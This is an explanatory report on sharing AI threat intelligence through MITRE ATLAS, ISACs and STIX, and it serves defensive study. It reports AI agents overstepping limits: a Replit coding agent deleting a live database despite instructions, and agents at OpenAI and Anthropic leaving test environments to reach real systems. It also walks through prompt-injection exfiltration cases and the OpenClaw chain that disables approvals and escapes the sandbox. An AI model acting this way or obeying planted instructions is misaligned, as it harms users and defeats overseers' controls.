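# Sharing threat intelligence and incident information about AI systems through MITRE ATLAS and ISACs

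## What threat information is, and why organizations exchange it

Threat information is anything an organization knows about an attack or the attackers that could help it or others defend themselves. Companies and governments have exchanged it for decades so that, for example, a bank that has just fought off an intruder can warn other banks. They are now extending the practice to AI systems, including chatbots, coding assistants and agents, which are more independent programs that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as email or a command line. Much of the vocabulary comes from the US standards agency NIST. Its *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes raw threat information from threat intelligence, which someone has analyzed and put in context so that a defender can act on it.

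An invented case shows how an exchange works. An insurer has an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can look up customer records. An attacker emails the company a message with a line of white text hidden on a white background. The line tells the assistant to find recent claims and add them to the web address of an image on an outside server. The assistant cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from the text it reads, so it complies, and loading the image sends the claims to that server. A security analyst notices the odd web request and reports the attack to an exchange, including the server's address and the wording of the hidden line. The exchange removes the insurer's name and passes the rest to its members. Engineers at one member, a bank with a similar assistant, change their mail filter to delete hidden text, so the attack fails when the attacker tries it on the bank three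 weeks later.

The aim is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention," a phrase that Johnson and colleagues credit to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security. The sender can benefit too. In one of their scenarios, a company posts a sample of malicious software, and a member with better analysts identifies the servers that control it and tells everyone. In another, a retailer doesn't disclose how thieves stole its card data, and within weeks the same method succeeds at several other retailers. These are teaching examples, so they illustrate what sharing could do but not how often it does so.

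MITRE is a non-profit American research corporation that works mainly for the US government. It maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of the techniques attackers use against ordinary computer systems. It also maintains an AI counterpart called ATLAS and an exchange for AI incidents. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs, are member organizations that exchange threat information within one sector. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) names finance, energy and healthcare among the sectors where such centers have proved effective.

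### Indicators and techniques

The server address in the analyst's report and the exact wording of the hidden line are both indicators, which are specific observable traces of an attack. File hashes, short fingerprints computed from files' contents, are also common indicators, and they can be used for AI with little change. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the hashes of malicious model files uploaded to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, along with an internet address connected to them.

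The rest of the report describes behavior, which security analysts break down into tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step, in this case getting data out of the company. A technique is the general method used to reach that goal, here making the assistant put the data into the address of an image that loads by itself. A procedure is the exact way the attacker carried out the technique, including the white text and the search for recent claims. At an earlier step, the goal was to take control of the assistant, and the technique was indirect prompt injection, which recurs throughout AI security and involves planting instructions in material that an AI system will read.

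Indicators go stale much faster than techniques. The security analyst David Bianco gave the standard explanation in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). The security firm Mandiant had just published a long report on a hacking group, and Bianco saw people discussing its list of domain names far more than its appendix on how the group's tools behaved. He thought defenders were neglecting the better material, so he ranked types of evidence by how much trouble an attacker suffers once defenders can detect and block each type.

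| Level, from the bottom up | What the attacker must do after a block |
|---|---|
| File hashes | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP addresses | Switch to another address or go through a proxy service |
| Domain names | Register and host a new one, which may take a day or two to spread |
| Traces on networks and machines | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure or rebuild it |
| Tools | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
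| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn new ways of working, or give up |

Bianco's pyramid predates attacks on chatbots, but the exact wording of a malicious prompt would presumably sit near the bottom, since an attacker can rephrase it in seconds. If the bank had only blocked the sentence from the insurer's report, a reworded version would have got through. Instead, it deleted all hidden text, which stopped attackers from hiding prompts that way, whatever the wording. As a partial remedy for stale indicators, Krawczyk and colleagues suggest fingerprints that stay similar when a model file changes slightly, though they leave the testing of AI-specific indicators to future work.

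The ranking is a practitioner's judgment unsupported by measurements, and it covers only the burden on the attacker. Indicators are still useful. Hashes produce almost no false alarms, and a security tool can load thousands of them automatically, particularly in a standard format such as STIX. Acting on a technique, by contrast, takes an engineer who understands the company's system.

### Vulnerability, attack, incident, near miss

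People often use these words interchangeably, but the reports they describe have different readers.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking anything in it. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) class this flaw, known as EchoLeak, as a demonstration in *The Agent Incident Registry* because they found no documented harm to a customer. The vendor most needs to hear about such a flaw, because the vendor can repair it. Under the usual practice, coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and holds back the details while the vendor prepares a fix. The flaw then gets a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which for EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711.

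This channel is not fully suited to AI. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), the channel lacks precedents for many cases specific to machine learning, and coordination gets harder when one flaw affects several AI systems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 36% of the vendors offered no way to report a vulnerability and 44% did not mention reports about AI.

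*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) follows an international standard in defining an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain unauthorized access to it or use of it. An attempt counts even if it fails, so whoever put the malicious model files on Hugging Face was attacking, whether or not anybody downloaded them. News of an attack is most useful to the next likely targets and loses value by the day, so organizations share it as indicators and techniques through ISACs and commercial feeds.

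An incident is an event at a particular organization. The OECD, whose definitions many regulators borrow, counts an event as an AI incident only if it led to harm. A wider definition is useful to defenders: any event in which an AI system was attacked, was used in an attack, or caused harm through its own failure. Kumar and colleagues record that in July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A CVE number would be of little help to other companies here, because they need to know what access the agent had, what its users had told it, and which safeguard failed. Incident exchanges collect reports of this kind, and they take care to protect confidentiality because the reports expose the organization concerned.

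A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the insurer's assistant had obeyed the hidden line and a firewall had then blocked the image, the insurer would have lost nothing and might well have had no duty to tell anyone. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act depends on harm, so it does not cover a weakness like EchoLeak until somebody gets hurt. Others learn of a near miss mainly when the people involved volunteer it, as aviation staff do in confidence through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

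### Incidents with and without an attacker

The wider definition of an AI incident covers three kinds of event. The first is an attack on an AI system, like the one the insurer suffered. The second is an attack carried out with AI. Krawczyk and colleagues describe criminals who use it to automate the writing of malicious software, mass-produce phishing messages that mimic official ones, and deceive victims with faked audio and video. The third is a failure with no attacker, as in the case of Replit's deleted database.

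Existing exchanges can most easily handle attacks carried out with AI, since a phishing email comes from an address and carries a link whether a person or a model wrote it. Attacks on AI systems require new catalog entries, but they still involve an adversary whose methods can be described. Failures with no attacker are the hardest to handle. Pustozerova and colleagues write that conventional security reporting assumes a "clear attacker-victim topology," in which an outsider exploits a weakness, the system's operator is the injured party, and a patch makes a repeat less likely. The Replit deletion left no hostile address to block and no adversary to profile. The company with the best evidence about such a failure may also be the one whose product caused the damage.

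Many harmful AI failures involve no adversary. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, dating from 2022 to early September 2026. Ninety-two had no adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. Another 199 were vulnerabilities that researchers had reported responsibly, and only two of those involved real harm. The 92 include failures of physical machines that run on older kinds of AI. For generative systems in which the agent itself acted, the cells of their table add up to 38 failures without an adversary, 34 of them harmful.

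These figures don't measure how often agents fail, because the catalog contains only incidents that somebody chose to publish. Harmless mistakes seldom make the news, which probably explains much of the high share of harm. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Still, the catalog makes it hard to argue that a scheme limited to attacks would capture most of what goes wrong. Testing has a similar gap. The researchers examined InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every case began with an attacker's instruction.

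Some events are hard to classify as either intrusions or failures. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI that were working on cybersecurity challenges broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and reached real systems at three organizations. To the victims these were intrusions, with traces that a defender could share and block, but to the developers they look more like failures without an attacker, because no person had ordered a break-in.

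### Many users, few models

The main argument for sharing more about AI than about ordinary software is that many organizations deploy the same few models, so a weakness that surfaces at one may be present at all the others. Rune Kvist-Dattani and Rajiv Dattani argue in a 2026 SC Media commentary that companies build agents on similar models and connect them to similar systems, and that if each keeps its incidents private, each has to discover the same problems alone. They founded AIUC, which insures and certifies AI agents, and would gain from common standards. Gekker and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, writing that a failure found by one organization often remains unknown to the rest until it recurs. They drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked information sharing second among the field's priorities. Several of these authors work for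 firms that sell AI security services, and the experts' ranking reflects their opinions.

Popular software has always carried this risk, since one flaw in an operating system exposes everyone who runs it. A vendor can usually patch a conventional flaw for all its customers at once, but no one has yet found a complete fix for prompt injection, so each company has to put its own filters and limits around the model. The warning therefore needs to reach the companies that deploy a model as well as the developer who trained it. Those companies may also need it sooner, because models change so fast that, by Gekker and colleagues' estimate, a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months.

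However, two companies with the same model rarely have the same system, because they give it different instructions, data, tools and permissions. Pustozerova and colleagues treat it as an open question whether incidents generalize from one agent to another, and they note that every component can work as intended while the combination fails. In such a case no single model is at fault, and a company that runs the same model in a different system may be unable to reproduce the failure. Incidents can also seem more alike than they are. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two vehicle collisions that a database might file under the same harm and the same technical cause, although different circumstances led to them.

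This probably weakens the case for sharing attacks less than the case for sharing failures that no attacker caused. An attacker who meets a slightly different setup can adjust the prompt and try again, so the technique is worth knowing even where the original wording fails. When a failure has no attacker, nobody is adapting it to work elsewhere, so a report of it is useful mainly to organizations that can compare their own configuration with the one that failed. It is also unsettled how to count a failure that occurs at forty companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists among its unanswered questions whether repeat occurrences make one incident or many.

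It is also unclear how much there is to exchange yet. Pustozerova and colleagues, citing studies from 2023 and 2024, report that attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to elaborate attacks on models. That evidence is older than most of the agents now in use, and hiding an instruction to an agent in an email takes far less skill than the attacks on models those studies covered.

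## How MITRE ATLAS turns reported attacks into a catalog of techniques

One analyst at the insurer in the invented case might call the attack a poisoned email, and another might call it a data leak through an image. MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) exists so that both can use the same name for the method and look up what others have learned about it. MITRE began building the catalog with Microsoft and other contributors in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from CyberDefenders, a company that trains security analysts. Anyone can read the catalog or download its data for free.

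### The matrix

ATLAS is a table, which MITRE calls a matrix. Each column is a tactic, arranged roughly in the order of an attack, from Reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the target, to Impact, in which the attacker does the damage. Each column lists the techniques that serve its tactic, and some techniques divide into sub-techniques. LLM Prompt Injection, for example, can be indirect, as the insurer faced; direct, in which the attacker types instructions to the model; or triggered, in which planted instructions take effect only when a later event sets them off.

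The insurer's attack would span at least three columns. The prompt injection comes under Execution, looking up the recent claims under Collection, and sending them out inside an image's address under Exfiltration. Splitting the attack into steps gives a defender several places to stop it. The bank in the example blocked the first step by deleting hidden text, but it could also have limited which records the assistant could look up, or stopped images from loading automatically.

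When MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021, 14 of the matrix's 16 columns, or tactics, came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). MITRE added the other two, which are now called AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers how an attacker gets to use a model, which may mean sending it questions like any customer or holding a full copy of it. AI Attack Staging covers preparations that only make sense for an attack on a model.

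CyberDefenders illustrates both with a 2020 exercise at Microsoft. The company's red team, employees who attack their own employer's systems to test them, chose a model that automatically allocated cloud computing resources. Without touching its code, they sent it enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled badly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. An analyst using only ATT&CK would have had trouble recording the middle of that attack, because building a copy of a model doesn't involve breaking into a system.

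ATLAS also contains case studies and mitigations, which are measures that can stop a technique from working. Each case study has an identifier, such as AML.CS0050, and describes one attack from start to finish, with a technique assigned to each step. Since MITRE (2021) changed the website in October 2021, the page for each technique has shown the case-study steps that used it.

MITRE wants ATLAS and ATT&CK to be used together, since an intruder may steal a password by ordinary means before attacking the model. In *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) promised that ATLAS would be updated to match each new version of ATT&CK. They also put both catalogs' data into a common format so that an analyst can view them in one tool.

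ATLAS can lag behind changes to ATT&CK. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026). The ATLAS data file that MITRE (2026) dated May 27 still had a single Defense Evasion tactic. A company that used both catalogs that month would have had to translate between them.

The catalogs have also begun to overlap. 三村 (2026) reported in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that version 20 of ATT&CK, released on October 13, 2026, added prompt injection and the removal of data by AI agents. An analyst could now file much of the insurer's attack under either catalog, so two reports of the same technique might carry different identifiers. That undermines the purpose of a shared catalog, at least until MITRE links the matching entries.

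### From report to entry

An outside contributor writes up the attack as a case study and submits it through the ATLAS website. (MITRE directs people with an ongoing incident to its separate, confidential exchange.) The website first checks the uploaded file against a schema, which specifies what a record must contain and in what form. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the documentation for the catalog's files, includes sample code for this check. The check can catch a missing field or a badly formed entry, but it can't verify that the attack happened as described. MITRE's staff presumably decide that, but the documentation gives no criteria for doing so.

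An analyst next maps the account to the catalog by breaking it into steps, identifying what the attacker wanted at each one, and looking for a technique that fits. Most steps will match an existing technique. A recognizable variant of one may call for a new sub-technique, and if nothing fits, MITRE can add a technique.

Colter and colleagues describe how work on a batch of case studies in 2024 led them to add four entries to the ATLAS matrix. Two of them, Discover LLM Hallucinations and Publish Hallucinated Entities, cover steps in the same attack. A language model sometimes invents the name of a software package. An attacker who notices this can publish malicious software under that name and wait for people to install it when the model suggests it. Either step would have been hard to describe with the older entries.

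MITRE also revises old entries. In September 2025 it renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation, because people by then spoke of agents with tools rather than chatbots with plugins. Such changes are one reason to cite a technique by its identifier, which CyberDefenders describes as stable, and to include the ATLAS release.

Finally, MITRE publishes a single data file generated from its source records. The website uses this file, and other people's security software can use it too. MITRE also publishes the data in the STIX format. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. They also described new forms that let outsiders submit techniques and mitigations as well as case studies.

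Many entries start with published research or a company's proposal rather than a victim's report. MITRE's staff write up the research, and companies propose material through the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research center with corporate members. The center's Secure AI project has contributed to ATLAS since 2024. That year, Standard Chartered and Verizon both submitted material that did not come from break-ins at their own companies. Standard Chartered pointed out that attackers can strip the safety training from models whose inner workings are public, and Verizon gave the example of a user on X who keeps posting ways around the safeguards of new models.

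### How strong the evidence is

A reader of the matrix could not always tell whether a technique had hurt anyone or had only worked in a laboratory. In version 5.0.0 of the data, which appears under September 2025 in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), MITRE added a field called technique maturity, with three levels of evidence:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
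- Realized: a threat actor, meaning a genuine attacker, has used it in a real incident against such a system.

The attack on the insurer would count as feasible if a university group had made a simple test assistant leak fictitious insurance claims. It would count as demonstrated if a red team had done the same to a realistic copy of the insurer's assistant, and as realized only if the theft had actually happened.

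The maturity rating applies to the technique as a whole, and as the definition is worded, a single incident is enough for the top level. A method that one gang used once in 2023 therefore gets the same rating as one that attackers use every day. The rating also depends on disclosure. If no victim of a technique discloses the attack, ATLAS will continue to list the technique as demonstrated or feasible, and companies that rank their defenses by maturity will give it too low a priority. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since added a filter to the website so that users can prioritize techniques by maturity.

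### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own devices. It connects to messaging apps and other accounts and can carry out tasks without asking for approval each time. Users extend it with "skills," add-on packages available from a public registry. It spread quickly in early 2026, and security researchers soon found ways to attack it. MITRE (2026) examined four of these attacks, dated between January 25 and February 3, and released its *OpenClaw Investigation* on February 9.

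In one of them, AML.CS0050, a single click by the victim let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. PromptRiskDB, an independent site, has a copy of the case study, titled *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, that lists nine steps, two of which are preparation. In outline, the steps are as follows.

| What happened | Tactic |
|---|---|
| The researchers prepared a malicious script and a website to deliver it | Resource Development |
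| A user clicked a link, and the script ran in the browser | Execution |
| The script made OpenClaw's control page send its access token to the researchers' server | Credential Access |
| The script got around a restriction on who may connect to the agent | Defense Evasion |
| It used the stolen token to log in to the agent | Privilege Escalation |
| It switched off the feature that asks the user to approve dangerous commands | Defense Evasion |
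| It made the agent run commands outside its sandbox, the sealed-off area meant to contain them | Privilege Escalation |
| The attacker's commands ran on the user's own machine | Execution |

MITRE's report includes techniques that match the main steps of the attack. The click is User Execution: Malicious Link, switching off the approvals is Modify AI Agent Configuration, and leaving the sandbox is Escape to Host. The attack exploited an ordinary web flaw and did not involve fooling the model. It was so damaging because the agent's safeguards were settings that any program holding the token could change. The flaw had a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253, so users could find out whether their version was affected. But six days after the last of the attacks, MITRE still listed the mitigations for all three techniques as "Still Under Investigation".

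The other three cases made more use of the model. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet. The researcher could read the passwords and keys for connected applications from the agent's configuration file, and gained full control of the agent's container by typing requests into the chat window. In another, researchers published a skill containing a hidden malicious prompt and exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. In the last, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose hidden text imitated OpenClaw's own control markers. An agent that read the page would run a script that added lasting instructions to its future system prompts, the instructions it reads before each task. The attacker could then send the agent new commands from a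 remote server.

MITRE then drew the attack paths as one graph and looked for techniques that kept coming up. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these chokepoints and lists direct and indirect prompt injection, the agent's use of its tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Blocking a technique that several paths share makes all of those paths harder. Against prompt injection, for instance, MITRE recommends guardrails on the model and limits on the tools an agent may use while it handles untrusted data. In the insurer's case, such a limit could have stopped the assistant from looking up claims in response to a stranger's email.

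Sundar writes that adversaries "rely on" the chokepoints, but the four cases don't support that claim. All four concern one product over ten days, and the attacker in each was a researcher. Prompt injection may recur because criminals favor it, or because it makes a quick and striking demonstration. MITRE also used maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world, but a thoroughly demonstrated technique can still be too much trouble for a criminal who can buy a stolen password.

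The report's claim to have discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw has another problem. The table of results does not mark the seven, and several of its entries, including Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning, had been in ATLAS since version 5.0.0 the previous September. This seems to be to the catalog's credit, since MITRE had described how an attacker could tamper with an agent's settings or memory months before it wrote up OpenClaw. Much of the work in February was recognizing known methods in a new product.

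Cunningham and Dotter say that the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, which is almost certainly this one, set a quicker model for analyzing major AI events as they occur. Volunteers in OpenClaw's community have since used ATLAS to organize the threats to the agent and its marketplace of skills. They maintain this work as a draft, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, and invite readers to report new threats.

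### ShadowRay, an attack in the wild

The OpenClaw cases reached ATLAS quickly because researchers wanted people to know about them. ShadowRay, which MITRE added in September 2024, took longer because the attackers wanted to keep it secret.

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI workloads across many computers. In late 2023 its developers dealt with several newly discovered flaws, but the interface through which users submit jobs still did not check whether they were authorized to do so. According to Colter and colleagues, security scans left this problem out because of a continuing dispute over whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Over seven months, unidentified attackers used the gap to run their own jobs on other organizations' machines, stealing sensitive information and mining cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate of almost $1 billion, which appears to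 be the value of the hijacked machines and computing time rather than a total of losses that victims reported.

The techniques in this case would count as realized under the definitions MITRE adopted a year later. They were more conventional than those used against OpenClaw. The attackers didn't have to trick a model, because they could submit work to the system without verifying their identity. It was an AI incident because of the target, which was clusters of expensive machines that often held valuable data.

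ShadowRay is also a good argument for cataloging behavior as well as flaws. Scanners look for known vulnerabilities, so a dispute over whether the flaw was a vulnerability was enough to make them miss it. A description of what the attackers did is accurate whichever side is right. However, MITRE published the case after the attackers had been active for seven months. Moving to monthly releases would have made little difference, since most of the delay came before anybody had noticed the attack and made it public.

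### How the catalog has grown

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 2.2.0 (October 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

The first three rows come from MITRE's release notes, and the tactic and technique counts in the last row come from its data file. The other two figures in that row are less certain. CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies and about 170 techniques and sub-techniques combined, so about 69 of those are sub-techniques. EC-Council, a body that certifies security professionals, gives the same totals and counts 35 mitigations, compared with 26 in version 5.0.0. These numbers go out of date quickly because there is a new release every month.

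ATLAS gained 18 case studies in the four years to September 2025 and another 24 in the following eight months. Over the same period, MITRE made it easier to submit material, sped up its releases and turned its attention to agents. Any of these changes would have lengthened the catalog even if attackers had done nothing new, so its growth does not measure how fast attacks on AI are increasing.

Cunningham and Dotter credit the Secure AI project with helping to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies in the phase that ended in April 2026. The project also produced guidance and code that a company can use to test its defenses by rehearsing attacks from the catalog, starting with prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. It also produced a searchable map of how the catalog's entries relate to one another. Cunningham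 and Dotter described plans for an AI agent that would answer questions from this map, and MITRE's *ATLAS* page on the code-sharing site GitHub now lists one.

### What the catalog leaves out

Colter and colleagues describe the case studies they added to ATLAS in 2024 as based on real attacks or on realistic red-team exercises. The copy of the one-click attack on OpenClaw is labeled "Exercise," and the Microsoft case that opens CyberDefenders' guide would be too. CyberDefenders is therefore only partly right to call the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals." An exercise can be very good evidence that an attack works, and it is often better documented than a crime, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone is likely to try the attack on a particular company.

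ATT&CK has much more evidence to draw on than ATLAS. Its section on business systems alone covered 178 hacking groups and 57 campaigns in the October 2026 release, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), so a bank can look up which techniques have been used by groups that target banks. The ATLAS data file, as MITRE documents it, has no list of groups. Its users can look up whether a technique has been used in a real attack, but usually not who used it or how often. MITRE addresses this mainly through the maturity field and its filter, which help, but only more reports from victims could supply the missing information.

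Security vendors supply much of the ATLAS material on agents. Version 5.0.0 added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents, and MITRE developed the agent techniques with Zenity, a company that sells protection for AI agents. HiddenLayer, whose researchers found the last of the OpenClaw attacks, sells AI security products and was a partner in the Secure AI project in 2024. These companies are well placed to find such attacks, and nothing suggests that their findings are wrong, but they have a commercial reason to study the attacks their products can stop. A catalog that relies on them will probably cover those attacks more fully than others. Secure AI's membership offsets this somewhat, because it includes organizations that mostly buy security products rather than sell them. Of the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank, five are banks and one, HCA Healthcare, runs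 hospitals.

ATLAS covers attacks on AI, so attacks carried out with AI mostly fall outside it. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic compared 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity with ATT&CK's techniques. About two-thirds of the account holders had used AI to prepare attacks, for example to write malicious software. Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK did not fully capture what made such attackers dangerous, partly because AI can chain many stages of an attack together.

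The number of techniques attackers use may be a poor measure of their skill. In Anthropic's sample, the least skilled people used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic found the stage of the attack at which they used AI more informative. The sample includes only users of Anthropic's own products whom the company caught and had enough detail about, so the averages may not hold for attackers in general. But if the finding is right, a list of techniques is less useful for judging an attacker than it used to be, and a report to an exchange should also record how much of the work the AI did by itself.

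ATLAS has no natural place for failures without an attacker, because each of its columns represents an attacker's goal. For example, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database. The ATLAS technique Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation describes the outcome well enough, but it is listed under Impact, the last stage of an attack in which somebody breaks in and takes control, and nobody broke in here. The other failures without an adversary that Kumar and colleagues collected would be hard to classify for the same reason.

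As its two entries on hallucinations show, ATLAS includes a model's invention of a software package only once an attacker exploits it. It has no entry for an invented name that only wastes a programmer's time or causes a fault in a finished product. This limit is reasonable for a catalog modeled on ATT&CK, and stretching the word "adversary" to cover a malfunctioning agent would make the entries less useful to people looking for intruders. MITRE may intend such failures to go to its confidential exchange instead, since Colter and colleagues compare that exchange to ASIAS, a program for sharing aviation safety data, where most of the important events also involve no attacker.

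## What a shareable record of an AI incident contains

Other organizations can learn from an ATLAS identifier which technique an attacker used, but they also need to know what to block, what to look for in their own logs, and whether the attack would work on their own systems. Security teams often exchange these details in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that software can read. The international standards body OASIS (2021) published STIX 2.1 in June of that year, together with TAXII, a protocol for sending the records between computers.

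### STIX and TAXII

A STIX record consists of objects and the relationships between them, which together form a graph. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), a draft that corrects the standard, sorts the objects into families:

- Cyber-observable objects hold facts that someone has observed on a computer or network, such as an email message, a domain name or a file.
- Domain objects hold an analyst's account of what those facts mean. They include incidents, indicators, attack patterns (roughly what ATLAS calls techniques) and courses of action, which can be defenses.
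- Relationship objects connect two other objects. For example, a relationship called "indicates" can run from an indicator to an attack pattern.
- Meta objects hold supporting material, such as labels that limit who may see an object.

A bundle packages any collection of these objects for sending. Every object has its own identifier, so an analyst can later correct one indicator or connect an old attack pattern to a new incident without resending everything.

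TAXII is a protocol for delivering these records. OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2020) defines it as a RESTful API, so programs fetch and post records through ordinary web requests. An ISAC can keep its indicators in a collection on a server, and a member's software can check the collection every few minutes, download anything new and pass any hostile addresses to a mail filter. OASIS designed TAXII for STIX but didn't limit it to STIX, so an exchange could also use it to send AI incident reports in another format if members had software to read them.

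### An invented hospital record

Suppose a hospital schedules appointments with an AI assistant built on a commercial language model. The assistant reads a shared mailbox, looks up the appointment list and sends email. Somebody writes to ask about moving an appointment, and the message contains a line, in type too small to see, telling the assistant to send the day's full list to an outside address for "confirmation." The assistant does so, and an outsider receives the names of 212 patients and the reasons for their visits. The hospital, the attack and every entry in the record are invented.

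The hospital's analyst starts with the evidence, storing the message as an Email Message object and creating Email Address objects for the sender and for the address that received the list. She then adds an Incident object, which in STIX 2.1 holds little more than a name and a description. An Identity object describes the victim, although it may give only the sector once the exchange has removed the hospital's name.

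She then adds her conclusions. An Attack Pattern object carries the ATLAS identifier for indirect prompt injection. An Indicator object holds a pattern that matches the outside address, and a Course of Action object recommends that a person approve any email the assistant writes to a new address. Relationships connect the indicator and the course of action to the attack pattern. If another hospital later finds the same address in its logs, it can send back a Sighting, a kind of relationship object that records where somebody has seen an indicator.

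With this information, another hospital could block the address and recognize the method. But to judge whether its own assistant was at risk, it would need details that STIX's designers did not have in mind.

| Part of the record | Invented entry | Where it fits in STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email | The original message, including the hidden line | Email Message object |
| Model and version | ExampleLM 4.2, through the developer's API, on May 12 | Software object for the name and version; extension for the rest |
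| System prompt | "Arrange appointments and confirm every change by email" | Extension |
| Tools and permissions | Can read the whole day's list and email any address without approval | Extension |
| Retrieved content | The plain text that the assistant received, in which the hidden line looked like any other | Artifact object for the text; extension to show when the assistant read it |
| Safeguards that failed | A filter that scanned only visible text | Extension |

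The AI-specific entries explain much of the attack. The system prompt made it routine for the assistant to send a confirmation, the permissions let it send one to a stranger, and the conversion to plain text removed formatting that might have exposed the line. This version of the attack would have failed at a second hospital whose assistant can only reply to the person who wrote in. The attacker could get around that limit by asking the assistant to include the list in its reply, so the second hospital should also check how much of the list its assistant can read.

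An extension can add fields to an existing STIX object or define a new type of object. It also needs a published definition, so that recipients know what the new fields mean. However, OASIS makes support for extensions optional, so a recipient's software could meet the standard but load the hostile email address and ignore the system prompt. Two exchanges might also define different fields for an assistant's permissions, and an analyst would then have to translate between them. The first draft of OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) covers how people should write extensions, but AI exchanges would still have to agree on the fields themselves.

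### Indicators that match exactly, and prompts that don't

The indicator in the hospital's record is an ordinary email address. If the attack had come through a malicious model file, the analyst could have shared the file's hash instead. A scanner can then check the hash of each downloaded file for an exact match with the shared hashes. Names of software packages and model repositories can be matched the same way.

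An exact match can still mislead if the matched item also has innocent uses. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a table of four internet addresses from the security company NSFOCUS's investigation of malicious models. The table gives no dates of earlier attacks for two of the addresses, and the latest attacks for the other two date from 2019 and 2022. One of the undated addresses belongs to Sri Lanka's education and research network. Blocking it might cut off a legitimate user without stopping an attacker who now uses a different address.

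Prompts are harder to match because an attacker can easily reword or translate them. The pattern language in STIX can search for a fixed phrase or for text with variable parts, but it can't match text by its meaning.

Similarity matching is an alternative. One technique that Krawczyk and colleagues describe for models and datasets is deep hashing, in which a program extracts an item's features and encodes them as a short string of ones and zeros. Unlike an ordinary hash, the code changes only a little when the item changes a little. The distance between two codes, called the Hamming distance, is the number of positions at which they differ. For codes of length n that differ in d positions, a simple similarity score is:

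similarity = 1 − d/n

Two 64-digit codes that differ in six positions therefore have a similarity of about 0.91. A defender could apply the same idea to prompts, comparing each incoming email with known attacks and raising an alarm whenever the score reaches a chosen threshold. A high threshold misses more reworded attacks, while a low one flags more harmless mail. Suppose that the hospital receives 10,000 emails in a day and that five of them contain attacks. These invented figures show what might happen at two thresholds:

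| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 200 |

The lower threshold catches twice as many attacks, but only one alarm in 51 is real, so staff may stop checking the alarms. Some false alarms would be hard to avoid at any threshold. For example, a security newsletter that quoted the hidden line would match almost perfectly.

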